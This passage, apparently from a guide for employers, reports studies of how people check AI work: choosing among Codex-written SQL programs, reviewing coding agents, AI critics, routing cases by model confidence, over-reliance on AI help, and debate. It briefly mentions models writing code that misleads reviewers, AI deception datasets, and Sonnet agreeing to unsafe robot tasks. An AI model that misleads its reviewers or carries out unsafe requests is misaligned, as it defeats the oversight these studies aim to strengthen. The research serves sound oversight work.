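Program A returns "Alice, Ben" and program B returns "Ben". The mistake in program A is hard to see in the code, even for an expert, but anyone can see from the table that neither of the two people named Alice has both animals.

People sometimes click the wrong answer, so the software doesn't eliminate program A after one response. Zhong and colleagues initially assumed that a person knows the right answer 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random. With three options, the person therefore picks the right one with probability 0.7 + 0.3 / 3 = 0.8, and each wrong one with probability 0.1. If the person picks "Ben", then

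probability of B = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.84

The probability rises to 0.98 if a second person also picks "Ben", but falls back to 0.40 if they pick "Alice, Ben". The researchers later replaced the fixed 70% with error rates estimated for each person and each type of database, much as Dawid and Skene's method does.

The software chooses the database by how much it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for two programs is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one is certain:

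expected information gain = entropy before the answer − expected entropy after it

In this example, the answer reduces entropy from 0.97 bits to an average of 0.54 bits, an information gain of 0.43 bits. If every student had a different first name, both programs would return the same output and the gain would be zero.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 240 requests with 11 university students who had no computer science degree or SQL experience. The students watched a 12-minute tutorial, and two or three of them worked on a typical request. The researchers compared the results with the labels that database experts originally wrote for the same requests.

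| Source of the program | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's most likely program | 78% | 65% | 43% | 36% | 59% |
| Students using the method | 83% | 80% | 73% | 47% | 75% |
| Database experts | 93% | 78% | 63% | 50% | 75% |
| Best possible choice from Codex's programs | 91% | 91% | 92% | 69% | 88% |

The students improved on Codex by 16 percentage points, whereas neither group of freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second study beat the model. Individual students picked the right output only 72% of the time, but the method combined answers from multiple students with Codex's starting probabilities. It was also cheap, with base pay of $1.25 a request. Total pay would have been $2.08 a request if everyone had earned the largest bonus.

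The students' tie with the experts needs qualifying. The experts wrote their programs without an AI's help, and they preferred short programs because the models of the time struggled with long ones. Two of the researchers also used their own method to produce the answer key, which could favour that method, though they changed the experts' label only when they thought their own was strictly better. Newer models would leave the students fewer mistakes to correct.

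Still, a nonexpert can recognise many of the experts' errors from an example. One expert's program for finding the youngest person returned a single name even when two people tied. Another, meant to list how many concerts each singer had given, omitted singers who had given none.

### What the examples leave out

Two programs can produce the same output on every database that people see but different output on a later one. People also can't tell much from the output about how fast a program will run on a large database or how easily another programmer could maintain it.

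For 12% of the requests, none of Codex's programs was right. If both programs in the example above were wrong and the person picked "none of the above", their probabilities would stay at 60% and 40%, because that response is equally likely whichever program is assumed to be right. The software would still recommend program A. An employer should therefore send a request to a programmer if several people reject every output.

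Some requests had no correct program. One asked which recording company was founded first, but the database recorded only when each orchestra was founded. The expert's program returned the company that recorded the oldest orchestra. One of the students noticed the problem and reported it in a comment box, but the method did not use these comments.

Security is harder to judge from examples because an attacker looks for inputs that nobody tried. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that should open files only in a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's version checks only that the file path starts with those characters, so it would also open files in "/safedir-private". A nonexpert shown that path would know the program should refuse it, but someone must first think to test it.

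Nonexperts also need to see the output itself. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals plain-English descriptions of how an AI had analysed some sales data, along with its results. They warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered bonuses to the three who did best. No flaw was obvious to everyone, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. Half of the participants noticed that the AI had tested only $1,000 when asked to find the best price between $800 and $1,200. Although all ten worked in marketing or sales, hardly any noticed that an analysis of sales peaks ignored holidays.

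Participants found explicit errors more often than omissions, as the warfarin example would suggest. Some asked for charts or concrete figures in place of statistical measures they couldn't interpret. In a second survey, Virk and Liu set out the AI's method in numbered steps, and eight of nine people noticed the pricing mistake. When Virk and Liu also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine noticed it. These groups are very small, and analysing sales is a more open-ended task than retrieving students' names. But the results suggest that translating code into English doesn't by itself make it easy to check.

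### Reading code for security flaws

Programmers can look for flaws in the code itself, but they miss many. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a University of California, Berkeley dissertation on software vulnerabilities, describes an experiment in which researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, including places where an attacker could insert database commands or run code in another user's browser. None of them found all seven, and their effectiveness was low overall but varied widely. Neither experience nor education predicted how effective a reviewer was.

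Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the variation between developers may have come from how readily they reported a problem.

The study doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from experience, because seven flaws are too few to measure a reviewer's catch rate well. Everyone in the study was a developer, so it also can't show how people who don't program would have done.

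### Overseeing a coding agent

People who review the work of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs on its own, can both read the code and run it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well 36 people with at least basic Python skills reviewed an agent's code. Each person completed two rounds of three tasks with an agent. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a defect that made the built-in checks fail, and one with a "silent" defect that the checks missed. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

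Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). Most of them did try to check the agent's work. The table follows all 71 silent-defect tasks:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the built-in checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
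| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without this kind of targeted check. In 23 tasks, they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work.

One task was to calculate a customer's balance from approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. The agent's program ignored refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal the bug, but a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would give a balance of $50 instead of zero. A bookkeeper who couldn't read the program could have devised the refund test.

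Between rounds, participants saw how their first three programs had done. In the second round, they were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were more often relevant, and they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. The improvement in fixing defects remained significant after the researchers adjusted for which tasks people had. Everyone received both feedback and practice, so either might explain the improvement.

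Seeing a failure also seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failing checks, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people.

### Choosing reviewers for code

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants who rated their Python proficiency higher fixed more of the silent defects (correlation 0.34). The six beginners fixed 16.7% of theirs, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1%, and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents was not associated with fixing defects, so employers have little reason to prefer applicants for using such tools every day.

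Participants' confidence also did not indicate whether they had caught the defect. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five on 79% of the tasks in which they missed it. They spent nearly twice as long on tasks in which they caught the defect (10.8 minutes, against 5.8), though finding a defect also gives people more to do.

These results fit the security experiment if years of experience are a poor measure of proficiency. The range of ability may also matter, since a study that includes beginners is more likely to find a difference than one with only working developers. But even the advanced programmers missed more than 40% of the silent defects, so an employer should test them too.

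The best test would mix correct programs with programs that pass their visible checks but have a known defect. Candidates should supply an input that exposes the defect. This shows whether they have found the real problem, much as asking where the error is does for a written answer. It also lets people who can't program show that they can judge a program's behaviour. Two defects per person, as in this study, would be far too few, especially since the rate at which participants fixed the defect ranged from 75% in the easiest task to 8% in the hardest.

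An employer could test candidates separately for each job. A bookkeeper who devises good billing tests may be the best person to check balances, but that doesn't show whether they can find a path such as "/safedir-private". The FindTheFlaws Python items would suit candidates who will read code, because the items require an explanation of the fault.

### AI critics

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether an AI could help experienced programmers find bugs. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to comment on problems in code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and recorded each one, so that the researchers had known bugs to test against. The researchers asked the contractors to choose bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts.

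Other contractors then reviewed the programs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took about 50 minutes per program. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to those of the contractors 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews and also because they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

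Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more thorough reviews than those who worked alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself, so their main contribution was removing false alarms. CriticGPT often reported nonexistent or trivial problems. The contractors who used it did so less often, though still more often than those who worked without it.

CriticGPT also found problems in answers that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT criticised one, contractors agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without its help, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers in which it claimed to have found a problem.

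The programs in these experiments were short, and people choose different bugs to insert from those that models produce by accident. OpenAI's later reviewer handles more realistic work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, gave it access to all of a project's code and let it run programs. They found that this helped it catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms. They also accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time. They estimate the value of a comment as

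value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose fixing a real bug early saves two hours, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes. On average, a comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 40 minutes, while one with a 10% chance wastes 16 minutes.

The AI reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote without human help, and 46% of those comments led to a change in the code. This shows that programmers found many of the comments useful, but the figures don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so the reviewer may overlook the same problems as Codex. Training could also teach a model to write code that misleads its reviewers.

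In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how many bad changes get past current models. They used 90 AI-written changes to Django, a toolkit for building websites, that had all passed a standard benchmark's tests. Using stricter tests and their own check, they classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change at three levels of effort and could write and run their own tests.

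| Model | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all nine combinations, the models had a catch rate of 41% and a false rejection rate of about 9%. Shen and colleagues estimate that about 17% of the Django changes that pass the benchmark's tests are wrong. If so, about half of the models' rejections would be mistaken. But the reviews were cheap, at about nine cents each for Opus, while fifty minutes of a programmer's time costs $25 even at $30 an hour, the lowest platform median for software workers.

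The models may have done better than these figures show, because for 32 of the 55 changes counted as wrong, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Two of the three authors work for a company that makes an AI review tool, although their results are not favourable to such tools.

### Tests, proofs and what the user wanted

Automated tests and machine-checked proofs can take over much of the checking once someone has specified what the program should do. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) compares what each method establishes. The payroll example below assumes a wage of $20 an hour and time and a half after 40 hours.

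| Method | What it covers | Payroll example |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The inputs that someone chose | A 45-hour week pays $950 |
| Runtime check | Each input as the program runs in use | The program stops if pay is negative |
| Proof | Every possible input | Pay follows the overtime formula for any number of hours |

Tests save people from rechecking the same behaviour after every change, but a program that passes them may still be wrong. Shen and colleagues counted 14,446 AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's original tests, and 18.6% of them failed stricter tests. A proof that a program meets its specification leaves no such gaps in the behaviour the specification covers, but the specification may not match what the user wanted.

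Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of the 2, while another might want 1, 3, 4, which drops the repeated number entirely. A program could be proved to do the first and still be useless to someone who wanted the second. Only the user can say which result they want, and they may know nothing about code.

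Experts can also miss gaps in a specification. In another of Lahiri's examples, a program had to find the elements that two lists share, and expert reviewers rated its specification as strong. The specification required every element in the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats. But it didn't require the result to include all the shared elements, so a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

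*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers could judge assertions, which are lines of code that check whether a program's output meets a requirement. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions (a false rejection rate of 26%) but only 49% of the incorrect ones (the catch rate), and were about equally confident in both cases. On two-option questions, reviewers with those rates would do better than trusting the model only if the model was right less than about 65% of the time. Plain English explanations didn't improve accuracy overall, and poor ones made people more confident.

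One incorrect assertion concerned a program that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. The assertion ignored pairs of equal numbers. Its code looks reasonable, but an example makes the error obvious to anyone. If the list is 2, 2, 9 and the limit is 1, the two 2s are close enough, but the assertion would treat the right answer as a mistake.

TiCoder, a system described in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), uses examples like this to find out what a user wants from a Python program. An AI writes several candidate programs and tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It then shows the user a test and asks whether the result is what they intended. For the shared-elements program, the user might approve a test in which 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 give 2, 3, and reject one in which 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 give 2, 2. TiCoder discards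 programs whose results conflict with those answers and keeps the approved tests for later use. Lahiri reports that 15 professional developers correctly evaluated AI-written code 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. Nonprogrammers might benefit too, as Zhong and colleagues' students did, but the TiCoder study didn't include any.

A clear specification can also help when an AI does the reviewing. In small experiments for *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a leap-year error. For bugs that depended on a particular business's rules, AI reviewers without a specification had detection rates ranging from 0% to 100%. The leap-year rule is common in training data, but a reviewer has to be given a company's own rules, such as paying overtime after 38 hours.

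The payroll clerk could supply that rule and approve examples of it, but approving examples settles only the cases they cover. A clerk who has approved the pay for a 45-hour week hasn't said what should happen when the week includes a public holiday. The answer may depend on employment law, which the clerk and the programmer may not know.

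## Giving reviewers AI help and deciding which cases they see

An AI can help a reviewer by finding sources, explaining its reasoning or stating its own verdict, and an employer has to choose which of these to show. The employer must also route each item, which means deciding whether to use the AI's verdict or have a reviewer judge it. The two choices affect each other. If reviewers see only the items on which the AI is least confident, they get its advice where that advice is most likely to be wrong.

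Three linked studies tested AI help and case routing together. Rishub Jain co-led the first at Google DeepMind and then led the other two, each on a wider range of tasks. Both methods worked in the first study. The gains almost disappeared in the second, and in the third the AI help made people worse at correcting the model.

### Routing by the AI's confidence

In the sentence-checking study described earlier, Jain and colleagues also trained an AI fact-checker, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, to judge the same 1,918 sentences. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains how they relate to each claim, and gives a verdict.

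The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the most common verdict. The fact-checker's confidence was the share of the remaining answers that matched this verdict. For example, if 27 of 30 remaining answers were "accurate", the verdict was "accurate" with 90% confidence.

The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the raters' majority vote on 80.6%. The researchers then kept the fact-checker's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' majority vote otherwise. This rule sent 280 sentences to people, or 14.6% of the total. On those sentences the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker only 60.5%. The effect of routing on overall accuracy is

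gain = share of items routed × (human accuracy − AI accuracy on those items)

which here is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or 1.6 points. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, higher than either people or the fact-checker achieved alone. Raters also found these sentences harder than the rest, but their accuracy fell less than the fact-checker's did.

The best threshold depends on where the fact-checker becomes more accurate than people, because a higher threshold gives people sentences that the fact-checker judges better, and a lower one leaves the fact-checker with sentences that people would judge better. Jain and colleagues picked 62% because it gave close to the highest accuracy on these same sentences, so the 89.3% is probably slightly too high. Other thresholds below 74% also improved on the fact-checker, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%. An employer should still choose the threshold on one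 set of items and test it on another.

When only low-confidence cases are routed to people, confident mistakes go unreviewed. The published figures imply that the fact-checker made about 236 mistakes. About 111 of them were among the 280 sentences routed to people, so people saw nearly half of the mistakes while checking only a seventh of the sentences. No one reviewed the other 125 or so mistakes.

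### Evidence without a verdict

To find out what help to give, Jain and colleagues split new raters into ten groups averaging 72 people. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the fact-checker's output. The table shows how accurate individual raters were on the 280 routed sentences.

| What raters saw | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong | All 280 sentences |
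|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts followed the fact-checker when it was right, which raised their accuracy. They also followed it when it was wrong, which Jain and colleagues call over-reliance, and this lowered their accuracy by about 16 points. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so an employer who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that the full output was mildly useful.

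Adding a confidence score didn't solve the problem. Raters who saw a verdict and a confidence score, but no evidence, also did significantly worse than unassisted raters when the fact-checker was wrong. This is surprising because the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or less on every sentence it got wrong, which should have warned raters. They had also read several explicit warnings that the fact-checker could be wrong. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much when offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy.

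Quotations were the only help that significantly improved overall accuracy. They were copied word for word from web pages, so raters could read them and disagree with the fact-checker's conclusion. Search results without selected quotations barely changed accuracy (68.7%), although raters who saw them spent the most time on each sentence. The AI seems to have been useful because it found the two or three passages that mattered.

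A reviewer of the warfarin advice could get the same kind of help. The AI would show passages about stopping warfarin before surgery, without giving its opinion of the advice. If one of the passages covered mechanical heart valves, the reviewer could see that the advice doesn't mention them. If the search missed that passage, the quotations would be as misleading as the hospital leaflets.

The researchers next collected enough ratings with quotations to take a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and using it in the routing raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, two points higher than the 89.3% from routing to people without help. The quotations may not explain the whole gain, because the new round was open to people who had taken part before, so some of its raters had more practice than the unaided ones.

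### What practice changed

A later round suggests that practice helped considerably. By then, unassisted raters from the same pool had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the routed sentences. Some had also worked on fact-checking tasks for other teams. The study doesn't rule out that part of the improvement came from weaker raters leaving the pool.

For these raters, quotations no longer made a significant difference. Routing to their unassisted majority gave 90.3% accuracy, and adding quotations gave 90.5%. Showing them everything, including verdicts and confidence scores, lowered individual accuracy on the routed sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

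Practised raters had probably learned to find the important passages themselves, so the AI saved them little work and could still mislead them. Quotations had raised newcomers' accuracy by six points, and practice raised unassisted accuracy by about seven. AI help may therefore be most valuable to employers with high reviewer turnover. Employers who keep the same reviewers for months should occasionally test whether those reviewers do better without it.

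### Nine sources, and few cases where people could help

Xu and colleagues published the second study in May 2026. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, which covered specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and deception by AI systems. GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited through Prolific answered them. The researchers left one source out of the routing tests because the model answered 98.3% of its questions correctly. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the routing rules and tested the rules on the other 952.

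The model was right on 68.9% of these questions and the human majority on 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9%, the opportunity defined earlier. The risk, where the model was right and people were wrong, was about 28%. A perfect router would have reached 77.8% accuracy. The best real one reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points better than the model alone, or about four questions. The study was far too small for a gain of that size to be distinguishable from luck.

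The router had little useful information because GPT-5-mini's confidence was similar whether its answer was right or wrong. The researchers had adjusted the scores to match the model's real accuracy on average, but that doesn't make them useful for routing. If a model is right on 69% of questions and always reports 69% confidence, its average confidence is accurate, but its scores don't show which answers to check. On the deception questions, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

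Unassisted people were also less accurate than the model on the questions where it was least confident. The researchers took the lowest-confidence questions from each source, 122 of which were in the test portion. On those 122, the model was right 37.7% of the time and unassisted people 28.4%. By the formula above, sending all of them to people would have lowered accuracy. Many were hard for everyone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, the human majority got 12.5% right overall and the model 19.3%.

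The researchers then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Human accuracy on the low-confidence questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own. Most of the gain came from questions the model had got right, where people improved by 17.4 points. On questions it had got wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

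### Dividing a question into parts

Xu and colleagues also tested subtask delegation, in which the model splits each question into subtasks, answers them and rates its confidence in each answer. People answer the subtasks where the model's confidence is below 0.8 and can correct its other answers. The model then combines all the answers into a final one. It produced an average of nine subtasks per question and sent about a fifth of them to people.

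| Source | Change in accuracy with subtask delegation |
|---|---|
| QuALITY (long stories) | +25 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18 points |
| FACTS Search (web research) | +10 points |
| Three deception sets | No change |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | −41.7 points |

Human accuracy on the low-confidence questions improved overall. Unlike the gain from showing people two suggested answers, this gain wasn't concentrated on questions the model had got right. Each source supplied at most about 30 low-confidence questions, so the individual figures are very uncertain. The subtasks failed on deception because they left out the question people needed to answer. When a transcript showed an assistant giving gardening advice, the model produced subtasks about gardening and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

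A specialist answer could go wrong in the same way. A model might divide the warfarin advice into when to stop the tablets, when to restart them and whether the hernia operation carries a high risk of bleeding. A reviewer could check all three and still approve advice that is wrong for the patient, because no subtask covers whether the patient belongs to a group that needs a different plan. This is a reason to have a doctor, rather than the model under review, write the list of questions, as in the hospital protocol described earlier.

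### Help that made corrections rarer

The third study, by Shi and colleagues (October 2026), is much larger, with 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The items came from eight datasets chosen because both people and models make mistakes on them. Raters judged, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and which statements about a culture were true. Three people judged each item without help, and three others judged it with each of two kinds of help.

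Without help, the committees of three were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the committees were right on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), and only Sonnet was right on 15.5% (the risk), so a perfect router would have reached 78.0%. People corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Google's Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though Gemini was more accurate overall. An employer choosing between a crowd and an AI judge as a second opinion can't decide by comparing their average accuracy.

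For one kind of help, Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers with reasons. Drawing on the earlier studies, the researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence. The other kind was a revised form of subtask delegation, in which Gemini had to state the purpose of the whole task and explain why each subtask mattered.

| Committees' accuracy | All items | Items the model got wrong |
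|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. Candidate answers cut the opportunity for correction from 12.7% of items to about 7%. People's accuracy rose on items the model had got right, by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 with subtasks, but an employer already has the model's answers to those items.

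Shuffling the candidates did little to help people pick the right one. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. In subtask delegation, people were supposed to supply missing judgements. But on the culture questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks in advance and left none blank in most sessions, so people were mostly reading the model's judgements.

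The effect of help varied widely between datasets. Candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on questions that needed web research, because the model that wrote them couldn't search. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on the dataset closest to specialist work, a small set of questions from legislation and medical sources about when to treat groups of people differently. On its 58 test questions, committees scored 37.9% without help and 69.0% with Sonnet's candidates. Sonnet scored 84.5% by itself, so the help brought people closer to the model's accuracy but didn't make them a useful check on it.

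These comparisons are observational. The researchers ran each condition as a separate Prolific study over about a month and can't show that participants were randomly assigned, so differences between the groups may explain some of the results. The two kinds of help also used different models, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Under both kinds of help, though, raters' accuracy fell by about 15 points where the model was wrong and rose where it was right. A weaker group of raters would probably have done worse on both, so deference to the model is the more likely explanation.

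### Why routers missed the corrections

Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, model and kind of help, each with several routing rules. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Some combinations did help. One simple rule compared the level of agreement among three unassisted people with that among five answers from Sonnet, and used the answer from whichever group agreed more. It raised accuracy on the test items from 67.0% to 67.9%, a small gain that is unlikely to be due to chance.

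That rule fails when the model is consistently wrong. On one group of robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet refused only two that people missed. But across the unsafe tasks, 39 human corrections went unused because all five of Sonnet's answers agreed. Agreement among people can also cause routing errors. On some logic puzzles, two out of three people wrongly answered "unknown" to every part, and their agreement outweighed a correct but less consistent answer from the model.

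Sorting items by subject worked no better. The researchers gave a language model a list of the kinds of question on which Xu's participants had outdone the AI, such as spotting social manipulation, and asked it to route items accordingly. This scored about one point lower than using the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Patterns found on one set of tasks evidently didn't carry over to the next, so an employer can't rely on a routing rule from another study without testing it.

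### Why the three studies disagree

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Unassisted human majority | 80.6% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| People right and AI wrong | Not reported | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Change from routing | +1.6 points | +0.4 points | −0.3 points on average |

Whether confidence pointed to items that people could judge explains the pattern better than the size of the gap between people and the AI, which was smallest in the study where routing did worst. The fact-checker's confidence dropped when evidence was hard to find or interpret, and people could often find or interpret it themselves. GPT-5-mini was least confident on questions that were also beyond most people. Sonnet's stated confidence carried some information, since it was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong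 one 73% of the time. But Sonnet was sure about many of the mistakes that people could correct.

Routing was also easier in the first study, which covered a single kind of item and chose and tested its threshold on the same sentences. The later two studies used separate items for testing, and the third applied each fitted rule to eight datasets at once. The third study's average also includes routing to people who had received help, whose answers had become more like the model's.

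In all three studies, people who saw the model's answers leaned towards them, whether these were verdicts, candidates or completed subtasks. Two kinds of help raised accuracy without showing this tendency. One was Xu's subtask delegation, but people who used Shi's revised version corrected fewer of the model's mistakes. The other was evidence with the verdict removed. The later studies didn't test it, so the case for it rests on one task, fact-checking, where a relevant web page usually exists. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers read the model's answer before searching and mostly found support for it, so it probably matters that Jain's raters never saw the verdict.

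### Debate with human judges

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Each side is meant to expose the other's errors, so that the judge doesn't have to find them alone. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong.

The early experiments with people used QuALITY, the reading test on long stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't make judges more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a story that the judge couldn't see, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues found the same in 2024 with language models as debaters, and judges did better still when the debaters had been optimised to persuade. These accounts come from the literature reviews in two 2026 papers discussed below, which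 also report that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story. Debate may have helped in those experiments largely by giving judges quotations from a story they couldn't read.

Later tests without hidden text were less encouraging. Jain and colleagues tried nine kinds of help, including a single-round debate in which raters saw two complete fact-checks with opposite verdicts. These raters were 64.9% accurate, slightly below the 67.3% of unassisted raters. The debate didn't cause over-reliance, but it also didn't help when the fact-checker was right. Raters may have ignored it, since it was twice as long as any other kind of help. Recchia's participants who read an argument for each option also did no better than the model.

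In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results from an October 2026 experiment. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned US policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market, and the false one was that it funded research and then decided the idea wasn't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements over three turns of up to 100 words each.

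Each judge picked a statement, read one debate and picked again. Of the 92 judges, 41.3% were right before reading the debate and 57.6% were right afterwards. Nineteen changed from wrong to right, and four changed from right to wrong. Another 80 judges questioned a single AI that argued for one statement with no opponent. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

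The improvement is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With 92 judges, the margin of error runs from about 48% to 68%. The judges also started below 50%, so some would probably have moved towards 50% just by guessing again. The test covered only ten topics, and no specialist checked the statements. In a related test, judges read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about another on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

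Combining judges worked better than relying on one. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate in small groups didn't improve judges' accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but it did make them more confident. Confidence was more informative when judges stated it straight after a debate. In the debate and discussion experiments, 61.3% of all judges were right, compared with 75.0% of those who put their confidence at 85 or higher. But only about a quarter were that confident, so an employer who relied on them would need another way to settle the remaining cases.

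### What a debate needs

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied why debate works only in some cases. A strong model answered a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged the answer. Unlike most debaters, the critic didn't have to oppose a correct answer. All the judges were AI models, so the results are only a guide to what people might do.

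Adding the critic helped with three of the five pairs of models, mostly because the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points. Judges rejected about as many correct answers as before. A reviewer of a mostly accurate model needs this kind of help, which raises the catch rate with few added false rejections.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised its objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions plausibly matter for human judges too, and an employer can test for them before paying for a debate.

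A critic might object that the warfarin advice ignores mechanical heart valves. A reviewer with the patient's record and the hospital's protocol can check whether the patient has such a valve and whether the plan should differ. If the critic objects that a second drug's dose is wrong for the patient's kidney function, a reviewer without a formula or table can only decide which side to trust. Debate is more likely to help with the valve objection because the reviewer can verify it. An employer could therefore require each objection to come with a passage, a test case or a line of the record that the reviewer can look up.

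The debate may not need to be long. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave most of the benefit and that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Stopping after one critique would save reviewers a lot of reading. The critique would also be much like the evidence that helped Jain's raters, except that someone has searched specifically for what is wrong.

### An order of work

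An employer can combine these findings in the following order, though no study has tested the whole sequence.

1. **Choose the items.** Send reviewers the items on which the AI is least confident, if a trial shows that people beat the AI on them. Add a random sample of the confident ones, because otherwise nobody will notice confident mistakes.
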